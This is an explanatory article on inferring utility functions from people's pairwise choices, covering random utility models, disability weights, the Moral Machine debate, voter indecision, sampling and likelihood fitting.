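# Inferring a utility function from many people's choices between options

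## What it means to infer a utility function from votes

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers. Anyone who has to choose between outcomes of different kinds, such as a health service weighing lives against eyesight, needs something like it. One way to get the numbers is to ask many people to choose between options, then find the scores that best account for their choices. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have used versions of this method since the 1920s, including to study the seriousness of crimes and commuters' choice between car and train. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to measure the health that people lose to illness and injury, uses it to compare illnesses.

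### A vote between two programmes

Suppose a health service can fund one of two programmes. Programme A saves 400 people from dying, and each of them then lives ten more years in good health. Programme B saves 1,000 people from spending the next ten years blind. The service asks 1,000 people which to fund, and 690 of them choose A.

The people who answer are called voters, even if there is no formal vote. The situation they consider is a decision scenario, and the two programmes are its alternatives. The features of each alternative are the properties that describe it (how many people it helps, for how long, and whether it prevents death or blindness). A choice between two alternatives is a pairwise comparison. It is also a forced choice if voters cannot answer "equal" or "undecided".

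*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) defines a function u as representing a single voter's preferences if u(A) > u(B) exactly when the voter strictly prefers A to B. When the list of alternatives is finite, such a function exists if the preferences satisfy two conditions. First, the voter must not prefer both A to B and B to A. Second, if the voter finds A no better than C, and C no better than B, they must also find A no better than B.

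This definition determines only the order of the utilities. A voter who ranks A first, B next and doing nothing last can be assigned utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 1,000, 2 and 1. Economists call a utility function ordinal when only the order of its numbers is meaningful, and cardinal when the relative sizes of the gaps between them are too. The service can use a ranking to choose between A and B as they stand, but not to work out whether A would still be better if it saved only 300 people, or whether two programmes like B would be better than one like A.

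Either/or answers can yield cardinal information if the service varies the features. Take a voter who counts each year of healthy life saved as 1 and each year of blindness averted as w, and adds them up. She scores A at 400 × 10 = 4,000 and B at 1,000 × 10 × w = 10,000w, so she chooses A if w is below 0.4 and B if it is above. Her vote shows which side of 0.4 her w is on, and scenarios with other numbers of people narrow the range further. But this inference works only if the formula describes how she chooses. A voter who picks A because she thinks saving life always comes first has no w, yet an analyst who fits this formula will still assign her a low one.

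A random utility model also uses the split of the vote. It assumes that a voter picks the alternative with the highest utility after random noise is added to each. She chooses A over B when u(A) + ε<sub>A</sub> > u(B) + ε<sub>B</sub>, where the ε terms are the noise. Noise reverses the choice less often when the gap between u(A) and u(B) is larger, so the gap can be estimated from A's share of the vote. In the logit model, the gap equals the log-odds of choosing A, which is ln(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.80 if A gets 690 votes out of 1,000. In the probit model, the noise is normally distributed. If it is independent for each alternative with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is √2 × 0.496 ≈ 0.70, where 0.496 is the point on the standard normal curve with 69 per cent of the area below it. The two figures differ mostly because each model measures the gap relative to its own noise, and neither is yet in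 a unit that a health service could use.

The measurement depends on people disagreeing. The psychologist Louis Thurstone defended this idea in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927) with an example about crimes. He argued that if 90 per cent of judges consider crime A worse than crime B, while only 55 per cent consider B worse than crime C, then A and B must lie further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C do. But if all 1,000 voters had chosen programme A over programme B, the gap between the programmes would have no finite estimate. And 690 votes for programme A could come from a population in which everyone leans mildly towards it, or from one in which 690 people are certain of programme A and 310 are just as certain of programme B. Thurstone derived the model for one observer who wavers from day to day, and called its extension to 266 different people "a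 weak point in the argument".

### Fixing the scores or inferring them

The health service could have set its scores without asking the 1,000 voters. It could have taken the scores from a panel of experts, or put a price on a year of life and another on a year of sight, then funded whichever programme was worth more. It could also have adopted an ethical theory. If the theory gives saving life priority over everything else, A wins regardless of the numbers. If the theory is to maximise healthy years, the service still needs a figure for w.

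In the Global Burden of Disease study, that figure is the disability weight, which runs from 0 for a state equivalent to full health to 1 for one equivalent to death. A panel of ten health experts evaluated 483 health states for the 1996 weights, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* lists nine studies, published between 1994 and 2015, whose weights for blindness range from 0.173 to 0.600. Differences this large can change which programme comes out ahead. At 0.600, programme B is worth 6,000 healthy years, more than A's 4,000. At 0.195, the weight from the 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, B is worth only 1,950.

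The study also switched from experts to voters in its 2010 round. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, surveyed 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through an open website. Voters read short descriptions of two people with randomly assigned health states and chose the healthier person. The team fitted a probit model to 379,492 of these answers and obtained weights for 220 states. The new weights had a correlation of 0.70 with the old ones, but the weights for many of the milder conditions fell sharply. Infertility fell from 0.18 to 0.01, and amputated fingers from 0.10 to 0.03.

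The 1996 experts had also worked by comparison, using the person trade-off, in which a respondent weighs extending the lives of healthy people against extending the lives of people with some condition. The 2010 round therefore did not simply replace fixed scores with inferred ones. It changed the question, who answered it, how many people answered, and the statistical model used to turn their answers into weights.

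### What the fitted number stands for

A fitted score may be a prediction of what people will choose, a measure of how good an outcome is for someone, or a judgement of what ought to be done. The arithmetic is the same for all three, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which one it is.

As a prediction, the vote on the two programmes implies that about 69 per cent of another thousand similar people would choose A. That can be true without A being better in any sense. The economist Daniel McFadden tested this use of the method in the 1970s, when his team surveyed travellers before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco area and modelled how each would choose between car, bus and train. He reported in Access Magazine that the team forecast BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, compared with an official forecast of about 15 per cent and an actual share of 6.2 per cent in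 1975. He added that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once BART was running. An accurate total therefore does not show that each of the scores behind it is accurate.

The wording of the question determines whether a score measures someone's good or a view about policy. A voter might compare blindness with a moderate episode of depression. If asked "Which person is healthier?", she may well pick the blind person, in line with the 2010 weights of 0.195 for blindness and 0.406 for moderate depression. If asked "Which would you prefer to have?", she may pick depression because she drives for a living. If asked "Which treatment should the service fund?", she may pick the one for depression because most of the people waiting for it are young. These answers are consistent,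 since she judged health, then her own life, then the use of public money. Models fitted to the three sets of answers would produce different scales.

The "healthier" question has no sensible answer for programme A, because the people A fails to save have no state of health to compare. Salomon and colleagues had to add separate questions about life-saving and disease-prevention programmes to connect their scale to death.

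"Which would you prefer?" is the most ambiguous of these wordings when the alternatives are public programmes. A voter might answer as someone who could go blind, as a taxpayer who expects to use neither programme, or as an official choosing for strangers. Dolan, Olsen and colleagues (2002), in *An inquiry into the different perspectives that can be used*, distinguished six perspectives a survey could ask respondents to take. Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-Thinking ‘The Different Perspectives That can be Used When Eliciting Preferences’*, found that scheme too coarse and asked who uses the treatment, who pays for it and who assesses its value. On their account, a respondent expresses a personal preference only if she is user, payer and assessor at once, and a social preference only if she assesses the matter as a decision maker on the population's behalf. If she instead estimates what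 the patients themselves would pay, she gives a proxy value, a guess about other people's preferences. After adding the timing and risk of the illness, they arrived at 23 possible perspectives.

*Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences* (Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether real voters respond to these distinctions. The researchers described pairs of life situations by seven features: physical health, emotional problems, loneliness, spending money, employment, housing and neighbourhood safety. One group of 1,020 people in the UK chose for themselves. Another group of 3,009 saw nearly identical pairs and completed the sentence "I think policy makers should try to bring about". The researchers then compared how much spending money each group would trade for an improvement in each of the other features. They found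 significant differences for employment and housing, but not for physical health, emotional health, loneliness or safety. People choosing for themselves ranked caring for a sick or disabled relative last among the employment options, below not working (which includes retirement). People advising policy makers reversed the two, so a carer's retirement counts as an improvement by the first group's ranking and a loss by the second's.

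The agreement on health is perhaps only mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to use personal answers in health policy. In pilot interviews with six people, some answered the policy question by referring to their own circumstances, so the researchers added reminders to the survey. If some voters still did this despite the reminders, the two groups' answers would look more alike than their considered views are. The experiment also left out length and probability of survival, so it does not cover a choice like the one between A and B.

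The disability weight is an example of a score whose meaning changed while its name stayed the same. The 1996 weights were meant to express society's judgement of the value of averting each disease, as *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains, while the 2010 weights rest on judgements of who is healthier. That change probably contributed to the fall in the weight for blindness, but the studies also differed in their descriptions of blindness, their respondents and their valuation methods, and no one can separate the effects after the fact.

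A question about funding comes closest to asking what ought to be done, but the score still measures only what voters judge. Thurstone scaled the seriousness of crimes "as judged", and allowed that the judges might be quite wrong by some objective standard. Deciding whether such judgements should settle a policy requires a separate argument.

### From Thurstone to web surveys

Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if necessary. From the fitted scale, he predicted that 83 per cent would rank seduction above forgery, and 82 per cent did. The scale's ranking sometimes differed from the direct vote. When comparing the two directly, 56 per cent thought homicide worse than rape, but rape ranked highest on the scale, which took all the comparisons into account.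 Thurstone thought this reversal might simply reflect unreliable data. The companion paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), set out the general model, with normally distributed noise and an arbitrary zero. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called the model's unit "frankly subjective" but valued the checks of internal consistency that came with it.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the logit version in 1952. It gives each alternative a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Duncan Luce reached the same form in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of picking A over B should not depend on the other options available. Benavoli places both in the same family as Thurstone's model, which differs in the assumed shape of the noise. McFadden, who drew on Thurstone and Luce, tied utility to the features of each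 alternative and the circumstances of each traveller, so he could forecast demand for a railway before anyone had ridden it. The web then made it cheap to recruit large numbers of voters. The 2010 disability weights drew on online voters from 167 countries, and a later European study, *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, produced weights within the 2010 uncertainty intervals for 141 of 172 health states.

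### The steps in order

For the health service with its two programmes, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Write the decision scenarios, including the exact question, and choose the voters.
2. Fit a random utility model to their choices.
3. Find out how far the voters disagree, and whether a single utility function describes them or only averages over them.
4. Combine their utilities into one function, by taking the mean or by some other rule.
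5. Fix the zero and the unit of the scale by tying it to reference outcomes such as full health and death.
6. Test the scores, for instance by repeating scenarios to see whether voters give the same answer, and by predicting choices that played no part in the fitting.
7. Apply the scores to the funding decision, and settle how much weight they should have against other considerations.

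## Writing the scenarios and choosing the voters

Whoever writes the scenarios settles part of the result before anyone votes, because a survey can measure only the trade-offs that its scenarios contain. If the health service describes its programmes only by how many people they help and for how long, the answers can't show how much the patients' age matters to voters. If the service adds age, the fitted model will give age a weight, and a voter who thinks age should have no bearing on treatment has no direct way to say so.

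### Features, levels and questions

Once researchers have picked the features, they choose the levels, meaning the values each feature can take. The levels have to test a trade-off at more than one point. Ten scenarios that all set 400 deaths against 1,000 cases of blindness would reveal little more than one such scenario. A survey that offers only five or ten extra years of life can't show whether voters care less about the step from ten to fifteen than the step from five to ten.

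The features also have to vary independently. Suppose every life-saving programme in the survey treats children and every sight-saving programme treats adults. A voter who always picks the life-saving programme may care about saving life or about treating children, and researchers can't tell which from the votes. If they assign each feature's level at random, some pairs will offer a life-saving programme for adults and a sight-saving programme for children, and choices between those will help separate the two explanations.

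Voters may also fill in what a scenario leaves out. Someone who knows only that one kidney patient is 30 and the other 60 might assume that the transplant is likelier to work in the younger one, and the weight on age will then include that guess. *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised experiment on kidney allocation that tested the effect of giving participants a prediction, such as the probability that the transplant succeeds. The prediction significantly changed how participants used the other facts about the patients, and it also mattered whether the prediction came from an AI system or from human doctors. A weight on age estimated from one list of features may therefore not hold for a longer list.

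Fitting a model with more features takes more answers, and people get tired of answering. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, described kidney patients by just three features (age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents), gave each participant 40 pairs, and fitted a separate model to 20 of each person's answers. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider it plausible to ask each person for a few tens of comparisons, but a burden to ask for many tens or hundreds. A survey with many features usually has to pool many people's answers instead of fitting a separate model for each person.

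### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. The visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers. The 20 types of character include a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a male executive, a criminal and a dog.

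A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve cover six dimensions, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status. The thirteenth is entirely random. Three more dimensions vary at random alongside the first six: whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the group's members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

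Awad and colleagues wrote the program that generates the dilemmas so that the effect of each dimension can be measured separately. In an age dilemma, for example, it pairs a boy with a man or an elderly man and never with a woman, so a preference for the young cannot be mistaken for a preference about gender. The program can generate about 26 million different dilemmas, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice. The data therefore cannot be used to measure response stability, which other researchers have measured by repeating questions.

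The survey is large, but its scenarios leave out uncertainty. Every character dies or survives with certainty, and the car never mistakes a child for an adult. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic and say it kept the project tractable. As a result, the answers can't show how voters would weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to one, which is probably the more common problem on a real road.

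Respondents most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. Dividing respondents by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of these preferences. Countries fell into three clusters whose preferences differed in strength. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a "Southern" cluster of mostly Latin American countries.

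The preference for sparing the young conflicts with rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government which ignores the preference will have to explain itself when a car sacrifices a child, but they did not argue that the commission should change its rules.

### What an average marginal component effect measures

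The Moral Machine's main results are average marginal component effects. A feature's effect is how much it changes the probability that voters spare a group, averaged over the combinations of all the other features in the survey. The effect of age was 0.49, meaning that voters spared the younger characters 49 percentage points more often than the older ones. Since one of the two groups always survives, voters spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%.

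This measure is attractive because researchers can estimate it without assuming anything about how voters combine the features, provided the features vary at random. But it is not a utility weight and can't be used as one.

The measured effect of age depends on what else varies in the scenarios. Suppose a voter follows a logit model and gives youth a weight of 1 and lawfulness a weight of 3. If the two groups differ only in age, she spares the younger one 73 per cent of the time, and the effect of age is 0.46 (0.73 − 0.27). If one group, chosen at random, is also crossing illegally, she spares the younger group 98 per cent of the time when it is the lawful one and 12 per cent when it is not. The average is 55 per cent, so the effect of age falls to 0.10 even though her values are the same.

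The measure also mixes how many people hold a preference with how firmly they hold it. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer to spare the young but care more about sparing people who obey the law, while the other 40 always spare the old. If the young and the old differ in lawfulness in half of the dilemmas, and each are the lawful ones equally often, the 60 spare the young 75 per cent of the time and the 40 never do. Across all voters, the young survive in 45 per cent of dilemmas and the effect of age is −0.10, even though a majority would spare the young if all else were equal.

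So 0.49 describes how Moral Machine visitors responded to the Moral Machine's own mix of dilemmas. Scoring a new dilemma requires a fitted utility function, and other researchers fitted such functions to these data to build a voting system.

### Adding a third option

Every Moral Machine dilemma is a forced choice. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this is why the results showed people wanting cars to value some lives above others. They analysed answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, recruited in samples designed to match each population by age, gender and ethnicity. One group had to say which kind of person a car should kill to save another kind, while a second group could also choose to treat both kinds equally.

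When forced to choose, 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men. When equal treatment was a third option, 97.9 per cent chose it. The first figure is striking because gender had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine. It is probably so high because Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time, so people who had to choose had no other difference to base their choice on.

In a second study, of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide who lives without considering personal features. Large majorities again chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obey the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 people would rather allow cars on the road that consider only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, than cars that also consider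 who the people are.

Bigman and Gray also imagined a Moral Machine that made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They argued that the same caution applies to gender, age and class.

*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, accepts that Moral Machine visitors could not explicitly ask for equality, but argues that they could still have ignored age when choosing. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. That is true, but an effect near zero could also come from two large groups with opposite preferences.

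In their reply, Awad and colleagues object mainly to the wording. In Bigman and Gray's first study, the first two options mentioned killing, but the third, equality, did not. Awad and colleagues pointed out that it would be just as accurate to offer a car that kills children and elderly people "indiscriminately". The second study described equality less favorably, and for half of the questions the share choosing it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower. Wording may not explain the whole drop, since the second study also used a different online panel and included no British participants. Most participants still chose equality on gender, fitness and status.

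Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine dimensions, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving and passengers versus pedestrians, all of which had shown weak effects in the dilemmas. For species, number of lives, age and lawfulness, the most common position was away from the midpoint. The sliders clearly contradicted the dilemmas only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

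Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. The pattern was the same among visitors who had moved the slider, but the starting position may still have influenced where they stopped.

Another problem with "equal treatment" is that it doesn't tell the car what to do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people want impartiality, a ban on letting personal characteristics influence the decision. The car still needs a rule for deciding, such as staying on course, picking at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim. These rules are all impartial, but they result in different people dying. Staying on course gives the person in the car's path no chance of survival, which some people would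 hesitate to call equal.

The three researchers asked 102 people about dilemmas of age, gender and status, each with one of these rules as the third option. Participants chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant a random choice and 61 per cent when it meant alternating. Their answers varied even more with the dilemma. They chose the impartial option 90 per cent of the time on gender and 74 per cent on status, but only 41 per cent on age. In Bigman and Gray's two studies, the figures for age were 77 and 61 per cent.

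The evidence therefore consistently shows that people choose to treat men and women equally when they are given that option, however the researchers word it. The results on age vary with the wording, so anyone who quotes a public preference about sparing the young should also quote the question.

### Priorities about the whole rule

A voter who wants to alternate between victims across a series of accidents can't express that plan with a single choice. Flanigan and Si show that this difficulty extends well beyond cars. In their model, a person has several priorities, and each one gives a ranking of whole decision rules from better to worse. A decision rule specifies a choice for every situation that could arise, while a pairwise comparison covers only one situation.

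This does no harm for some priorities. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible can apply that aim to each situation separately. But other priorities depend on what the rule does in other situations. Proportionality requires each group to get its due share overall. Egalitarianism requires that nobody does too badly in the long run, and equal treatment requires the same decision in cases that differ only in, say, the patient's race. A voter who wants the health service's spending to reach every region over the next decade can't use that aim to choose between programmes A and B without knowing what else the service will fund.

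Flanigan and Si's simplest example has two recipients, here called Ana and Ben, and two identical goods. An egalitarian wants them to get one each, so she would give the first good to Ana if the second is going to Ben, and to Ben if the second is going to Ana. But when she is asked who should get the first good, she isn't told who will get the second. The two possibilities balance exactly, so her egalitarianism gives her no reason to choose one recipient over the other.

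Suppose she is also related to Ana, and gives family a weight of 5 per cent and equality a weight of 95 per cent. Only family then affects her answers, so she favours Ana for both goods. A standard model fits those answers perfectly and recommends giving Ana everything. By the voter's own weights, that outcome scores 0.05 out of 1, while giving each person one good scores 0.975.

Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority balances out in this way, a voter who holds it and a voter who doesn't will give the same pattern of answers, apart from the amount of noise. No method that relies on single comparisons can therefore recover the priority's weight, however many questions voters answer.

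Slightly unequal priorities can mislead in a different way. A voter who thinks Ana should get a little more than half may find it slightly worse to leave Ana with nothing than to leave Ben with nothing. Each answer then leans towards Ana, and the fitted rule again gives Ana both goods, although the voter wanted Ana and Ben to have one each.

The proof assumes that the voter gives equal consideration to every way the rest of the rule might go, but real voters may not. A voter who knows that Ben got the last good will choose Ana for that reason. Researchers could partly fix this by adding the background to the scenario as a feature, for example by stating which region received last year's money, but this works only for backgrounds they think of. Flanigan and Si propose first asking people to describe their priorities in their own words, then interpreting their comparisons in that light, but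 they have not yet tried this with real voters.

### Indecision

A voter may also be unable to answer a question that is well suited to a single comparison. Researchers often assume that people are undecided only when two options are about equally good. If so, forcing them to choose would split their votes evenly and do no harm.

McElfresh and colleagues tested how letting people answer "flip a coin" affects the results, using 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They made 60 people choose a patient and gave another 62 the coin-flip option. The forced group gave 83 per cent of its votes to the more popular patient in each pair. In the other group, 275 of the 930 answers were coin flips. The popular patients' share in that group is 89 per cent if the coin flips are discarded and 77 per cent if each counts as half a vote for each patient. Both shares differ significantly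 from the forced group's, so neither way of treating coin flips reproduces what people do when they have to choose.

The researchers also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drinks less, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. A model fitted to the forced answers would give a large weight to a difference of one drink a week.

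McElfresh and colleagues' second experiment had 132 people in each group. In the group that could flip a coin instead of choosing, 106 people did so at least once. The researchers tested whether people are undecided when the alternatives are too similar, when both are good, when both are bad, or when each is better in some respect. No single explanation fitted everyone. The one based on similarity did well for many participants, and it predicted answers not used in the fitting better than a standard logit model did, even in the group that had to choose.

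The wording of the undecided option could help separate these reasons. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) has people and language models choose which patient should get a kidney. In some tests of the models, it replaces the coin flip option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney" or "Both patients are too similar".

Flanigan and Si divide indecision into indifference and conflict. Their model adds up a voter's reasons for each alternative separately. If a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, both totals are close to zero and she is indifferent. If it will hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers, both totals are large and she is in conflict. A random utility model uses only the difference between the totals. That difference may be near zero in both cases, and the model then predicts that she is about equally likely to choose either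 alternative.

To see whether real people experience this indecision, Flanigan and Si went back to transcripts of 20 interviews in which participants talked through three kidney decisions each. Eighteen participants showed signs of indecision, eight of them on at least two of the three decisions. One said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, so 18 is probably an upper estimate.

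They then used simulated voters to estimate the damage from forcing a choice. When undecided, these voters either flipped a coin, followed their most important decisive priority, or picked the alternative most like themselves. The estimated weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Most decisions based on those weights were still good, with an average loss of 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the available utility, but the worst-case loss was 17 to 39 per cent of the maximum range. A health service that only needs good decisions on average could accept these errors. They matter more if it wants to publish the weights or avoid even one terrible decision.

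Letting the simulated voters report indecision made learning much faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 out of a maximum of 2, compared with 0.16 for voters who always chose and 0.34 when the analyst discarded the undecided answers. Asking voters to distinguish conflict from indifference added almost nothing. These gains depend on voters reporting their indecision honestly, and real voters may say "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking. The computer also picked each question to be as informative as possible, which a printed survey cannot do.

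### Who votes

An open website is the cheapest way to reach many people, but visitors decide for themselves whether to take part. According to *Inside the Moral Machine*, they arrived in waves after news coverage, videos by popular livestreamers and posts on Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. The standard error of the age effect is just 0.0008, but it measures only random sampling error, not any bias caused by who chose to visit.

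Paid online panels give researchers more control, because researchers can set quotas for age or gender, randomly assign people to different versions of the question and exclude anyone who isn't paying attention. Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people from their first study for failing attention checks. Quotas can still be hard to fill. Bigman and Gray's American sample had 328 people in the oldest age group when it should have had 467. Quotas also don't change the fact that panel members have chosen to answer surveys for money.

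Interviewing people in randomly chosen households comes closest to a representative sample and reaches people who are never online, but the cost limits how many questions and countries a study can cover. Awad and colleagues judged that testing nine dimensions on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be nearly impossible.

Researchers can also ask only the people whom the decision affects, as they have done with donors, volunteers and recipients in food allocation. Blind people know what programme B would prevent, which most other voters have to imagine, but they also have a stake in the answer. McElfresh and colleagues note that a small panel poses a different statistical problem from a poll. If 20 representatives are the whole electorate, a model has to predict only their future answers, and it doesn't matter whether they resemble anyone else.

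When a sample doesn't match the population, researchers can reweight it so that groups with too few voters count for more. Suppose 80 per cent of the voters are under 40 and 75 per cent of them choose programme A, while only half of the older voters do. The raw vote for A is 70 per cent. If the population is evenly divided between the two age groups, the reweighted vote is 62.5 per cent. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the few older voters now carry half the total weight. An estimate from 1,000 voters is then about as precise as one from a balanced sample of 640.

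Reweighting works only if the older people who voted resemble those who didn't. If only 35 per cent of all older people would choose A, the true overall figure is 55 per cent, and adjusting for age won't correct the estimate. Researchers can adjust only for characteristics they have recorded, and only 492,921 Moral Machine users completed the optional survey about themselves. Reweighting also can't add an option that the question left out.

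Researchers must also decide which population to match. The 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. A worldwide average could count every respondent equally, count every country equally, or weight each country by its population, and researchers cannot determine from the data which of these is right.

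## Fitting a utility function to the choices

After the vote, the health service needs a rule that can score programmes nobody voted on. The simplest approach is to treat all the voters as one person who answers many times, with one utility function and some noise. This pooled model is wrong wherever people hold different values, and other models let the weights vary between people. But most of those models build on the same calculation, which is easiest to follow with a single set of weights.

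### From features to probabilities

Let x be the list of an alternative's features, written as numbers, and let β be a list of weights of the same length. The linear utility function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

u(x) = β·x = β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

A voter chooses A over B with probability F(β·(x<sub>A</sub> − x<sub>B</sub>)), where F rises from 0 to 1 with a shape that depends on the noise. In the logit model, F(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). In the probit model, F(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. Both models give a probability of one half when the two options have equal utility.

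Suppose the health service describes each programme by how many hundreds of people it saves from death and how many hundreds it saves from blindness, each for ten years. Programme A is then (4, 0) and programme B is (0, 10). Since 690 of 1,000 voters chose A, the logit model gives 4β<sub>1</sub> − 10β<sub>2</sub> = 0.80. One equation can't determine both unknowns, so the service asks again with a version of A that saves only 300 people. If 550 of 1,000 voters choose it, then 3β<sub>1</sub> − 10β<sub>2</sub> = 0.20. Solving the two equations gives β<sub>1</sub> = 0.60 and β<sub>2</sub> = 0.16, so preventing ten years of blindness counts for 0.27 times as much as saving ten years of life.

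These weights predict a tie between the original programme A and a programme that saves 1,500 people from blindness. Suppose the service also asks 1,000 voters to choose between these two programmes, and 540 choose A. No pair of weights fits all three results exactly, so the service needs a rule for deciding which weights fit best.

### Maximising the likelihood

The usual rule is to pick the weights that make the votes actually cast as probable as possible. Let y<sub>i</sub> be 1 if answer i went to the first alternative and 0 if it went to the second, and let Δ<sub>i</sub> be the difference between their features. The log-likelihood of the answers is

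ℓ(β) = Σ [ y<sub>i</sub> ln F(β·Δ<sub>i</sub>) + (1 − y<sub>i</sub>) ln(1 − F(β·Δ<sub>i</sub>)) ].

In general no formula gives the best β directly, so a computer searches for it. For the three scenarios above, the logit model's best weights are β<sub>1</sub> = 0.52 and β<sub>2</sub> = 0.13, so β<sub>2</sub>/β<sub>1</sub> = 0.25. With these weights, the model predicts that the life-saving programme gets 68.6, 56.5 and 53.3 per cent of the vote. The actual shares were 69, 55 and 54 per cent.

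The search is easy because the log-likelihood is concave: it curves downwards everywhere, so it has no second, lower peak where the search could get stuck. In the logit model, the second derivative of ln F(z) is −F(z)(1 − F(z)), which is always negative, so each answer contributes a concave function of z. Since z is a weighted sum of the β's, each contribution is also concave in the β's, and so is their sum, the log-likelihood. The transport researcher Michel Bierlaire credits McFadden with proving this in 1974 for utilities that are linear in their weights. The probit log-likelihood is also concave, according to the lecture notes *Discrete choice*, and the standard search method usually converges very quickly for both models.

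Two analysts with the same answers and the same model will therefore get the same weights, provided the likelihood has a single highest point. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, state that the features must vary in enough independent directions for there to be at most one such point. If two features always vary together, many combinations of weights can tie for the best fit.

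### What a 90 per cent win rate means

Suppose voters compare two hospital improvements, each against leaving the hospital as it is. A shorter waiting list wins 75 per cent of the choices and a new stroke unit wins 90 per cent, so the odds of choosing them are three to one and nine to one. The logit model takes the logarithm of these odds to get the utility gap between each improvement and no improvement, so odds of nine to one do not mean that the stroke unit is worth nine times as much as no improvement. The stroke unit's utility gap is twice the waiting list's, because the logarithm of nine is twice the logarithm of three.

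| | Gap at 75% | Gap at 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 9 = 2.20 | 2.0 |
| Probit | 0.67 | 1.28 | 1.9 |

The stroke unit is therefore worth about twice as much as the shorter waiting list. The two models give similar results here, and even closer ones when votes are near an even split. The first two programme scenarios, with shares of 69 and 55 per cent, give a ratio of 0.27 between the weights under either model. The results diverge when votes are lopsided. An improvement that won 99 per cent would be worth 4.2 times as much as the shorter waiting list in the logit model and 3.4 times as much in the probit model.

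The two ways of writing the Bradley–Terry model cause some confusion. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an alternative's strength from its utility, which is the logarithm of its strength. If leaving the hospital alone has a strength of 1, the waiting list has a strength of 3 and the stroke unit 9. Anyone who reads strengths as values will wrongly conclude that the stroke unit is worth three times as much as the waiting list.

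Other assumptions about noise change the ratio more than switching from logit to probit does. If one voter in ten clicks at random and the rest follow the logit model, the attentive voters must have chosen the waiting list 78 per cent of the time and the stroke unit 94 per cent of the time, and the ratio rises to 2.3.

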